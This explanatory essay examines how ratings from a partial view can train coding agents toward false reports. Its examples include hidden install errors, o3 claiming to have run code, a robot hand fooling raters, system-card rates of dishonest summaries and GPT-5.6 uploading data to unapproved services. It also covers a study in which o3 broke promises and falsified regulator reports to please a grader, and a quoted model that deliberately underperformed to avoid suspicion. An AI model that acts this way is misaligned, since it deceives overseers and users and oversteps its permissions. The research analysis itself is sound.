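When an agent is asked to install NumPy, the best approach is to hide the routine output, but this never looks best to a rater who sees only the log. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same as if the agent had skipped the job, and if it fails, the rater sees an error. A rater who assumes the job was done therefore teaches the agent to do nothing, while one who suspects it was skipped teaches the agent to produce long logs that she doesn't want.

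Some raters read only a coding agent's final message, which may end with "All tests pass." If a rater usually believes this claim, the agent can gain by writing it without running the tests. The agent can also gain by filling its reports with unnecessary output if the rater marks down every report that lacks proof. The agent's freedom to write the message probably makes these problems worse. Lang and colleagues exclude this freedom from their analysis by assuming that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, and not directly on the agent's actions.

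In both installation examples, the rater wouldn't have to guess if she had a little more access. She could read the commands and see the one that throws away errors, or use the computer to type "import numpy" and find out whether the library was installed.

### Correcting for what raters can't see

Developers could also keep the partial view and train the reward model on a more accurate description of the rater. If they knew how likely she thought each possibility was, they could look for true values that explain her choices.

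This works in the NumPy example. A silent log could mean either a quiet success or no attempt, but developers can infer the value of stopping without an attempt from the rater's choices among other logs. If they also know how likely she thinks it is that a silent log means success, only one value for a quiet success fits her choices.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to throw away errors. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, her choices depend only on the average of their values. A success is actually worth 10 in either case, but her choices would be the same if it were worth 20 when the agent had arranged to hide errors and 0 when it hadn't. If the reward model assigned values of 20 and 0, the agent would learn to hide errors, even though the developers had described the rater perfectly. More ratings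 of the same kind wouldn't show which pair of values is correct.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Standard training led to the wrong behavior in all four. When they built the rater's beliefs into the training, the agent learned the best behavior in three. In the fourth, a CUDA task, it still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes, also a CUDA task, to luck, because the rater's choices there also left some ambiguity.

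Real raters are much harder to describe than a simulated one, because their beliefs differ from person to person and nobody holds in mind a probability for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in describing a rater's beliefs cause small mistakes in the learned values, but only if the ratings leave no ambiguity.

The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, since apparent and true values would then match on average. For example, if she knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA, she would treat every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training would make it even less realistic because it keeps changing the agent's behavior.

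They also suggest mixing a few expensive ratings from a full view with many cheap ones from a partial view. For coding agents, some raters would inspect everything, which is probably more practical than modeling what all the others believe.

### The robot hand

The clearest real example is a simulated robot described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in which the robot came closer to doing its task. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

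Human judgments very probably caused this behavior, because the robot's reward came from a model of those judgments rather than from a program that measured its grip. The robot may first have put its hand there by accident, but people's choices then reinforced the behavior. The remedy also supports this explanation, since it changed what people could see.

The robot's task was simple, and a second camera angle would have exposed the trick. Coding agents do more complicated work and learn from several kinds of reward, including tests, so their faults are much harder to trace to human ratings.

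### Claims to have run code

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code even though it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model often defended them by making up more details.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behavior in o3-mini, a smaller model. In their example, a user asks for the result of some code and insists that the model follow the algorithm exactly as written. They report that on some difficult requests, the model's private reasoning often shows that it is deceiving the user on purpose. That would rule out an innocent mistake in those cases, but it wouldn't explain how the model came to behave this way.

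The behavior is what one would expect if raters had judged the answers by reading them. "I ran this and got 42" sounds more reliable than "I estimated this," and a rater who doesn't check can't tell when the first claim is false. Halstead and Westover make much the same argument about a reward model that sees only the model's output. Such a reward model will tend to score an answer higher if it claims to have followed the requested procedure, since the reward model can't check whether that happened. They offer this as a hypothesis and suggest alternatives, with experiments to tell them apart. Their argument also doesn't depend on human raters, because a program with the same limited view could make the same mistake.

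Imitation is one of at least three other plausible causes. People who post a program's output online have usually run the program, so a language model trained on their writing may also claim to have run programs.

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* links the model's odd behavior to another possible cause, a new kind of training in which o3 learned through reinforcement learning when and how to use tools. A model that could run code during most of its training might say out of habit that it ran code, even when it no longer can.

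The third is training on tests or known answers. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a false account of how the model got there doesn't lower the reward. Such training wouldn't necessarily encourage false accounts, but it would encourage the model to guess confidently rather than admit failure.

To separate these causes, a developer could count false claims at each stage of training. The most likely cause would be imitation if the claims were common before the model received any feedback, and the ratings if they became more common only after training on human ratings. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who read the work and one on ratings from people who ran it. Wen and colleagues' experiment with student raters comes closest to this, but its rewards came from tests that stood in for human ratings.

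According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that ChatGPT may claim to have done a great job on a website when it hasn't. A user can expose that false claim by opening the website, which is also the easiest check for a rater to make.

### False reports in the system cards of 2026

Developers now publish some measurements of false reporting in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic (2026) released one in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. Digital Applied (2026), citing this card, reports that Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

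This is a very large improvement, so developers evidently don't have to accept false summaries. But it doesn't show what caused the high rate or what lowered it. The two models differ in many ways besides any change in how people or programs rated them. Better raters could have lowered the rate, but so could automatic checks that compare each summary with the trace.

A low rate on one test also doesn't mean the problem is gone. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes another part of the same card, a review of 886 sessions in which Anthropic staff used Mythos 5. The review identified six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Raters who read only the final message might prefer a confident guess to an honest admission of doubt, but tests that cover only the end result would also reward a guess that happened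 to be right.

Progress hasn't been steady either. In a later card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models. The model more often complied when operators told it to assert things it knew to be false. This differs from inventing a success, and seems to have more to do with obedience than with how raters inspect work.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This figure isn't a rate of false success reports, because it includes actions such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services as well as making up research results.

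OpenAI partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task". Human raters could encourage this by preferring work that looks finished. Tests that give full reward for a completed task and none for an honest partial result would encourage it at least as strongly. The system cards show that false reports and related faults occur, and roughly how often in certain settings, but they don't isolate the effect of human ratings.

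### Siding with the grader

The effects described so far require only that the agent repeat whatever scored well. A capable model might also infer what its grader wants and act on that inference in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this tendency grew during a training run of o3. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI.

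A model that tries to please its grader is hard to recognize, because the grader mostly rewards what users and developers want. To tell the difference, Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the automatic grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies tended to do what their documents said the grader preferred, the grader had more influence on the model than the other party.

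Most of the preferences were about trivial points of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. The researchers tested four versions of o3 from different points in the run, all without safety training, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more often, whichever party's preference it conflicted with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little between versions. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

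In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
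|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second task, where the model could falsify a report to a regulator. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well, and much less honest when it believed the opposite.

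The researchers examined several explanations for the change, including that later versions had learned the documents better or were more likely to recall them because they reasoned at greater length. They concluded that none adequately accounted for it. They also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership, and it usually identified which party a model had been trained to please. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, so the method isn't fully reliable.

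The study doesn't show that human ratings made o3 dishonest, because the grader in the documents was a program and automatic scoring could have produced the whole effect in that training run. OpenAI also didn't release the versions of o3 in the study to the public. If anything, the results strengthen the case that training on automatic scores can cause some of the behavior that people might otherwise blame on careless raters.

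They are still relevant to human ratings, because a reward model trained on them is also an automatic grader. An agent that learns what this grader accepts may also learn what the raters failed to notice. Models sometimes take into account that someone might check their work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from one of Anthropic's system cards, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

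Researchers could use the same method to study inspection directly, by training one copy of a model on documents in which raters always run the code and another on documents in which raters read only the final message. If the second copy falsely reported success more often, that would be good evidence that its honesty depended on what it expected raters to check.

### What each way of rating rewards

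A reward model can learn only from differences that affect the ratings. Reading the trace lets raters respond to many more differences, though these may include differences in the agent's stated thoughts, which Jain and colleagues' verifier seemed to rely on. Running the code reveals others, though raters may still accept a program that passes only simple tests. Hidden tests can cover more cases than a person would try.

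| Way of rating | What it tends to reward | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the final message | Clear explanations, confident claims, signs of a finished job | False claims, skipped checks, faults in the product |
| Reading the trace | Sensible steps, checks that passed, reports that match the record | Faults outside the agent's own checks, especially in long sessions |
| Running the code | Features that work when the rater tries them, attractive design | Faults on untried inputs, poor security, forbidden steps along the way |
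| Running hidden tests | Correct behavior in the cases that the tests cover | Untested requirements, readability, false statements in the report |
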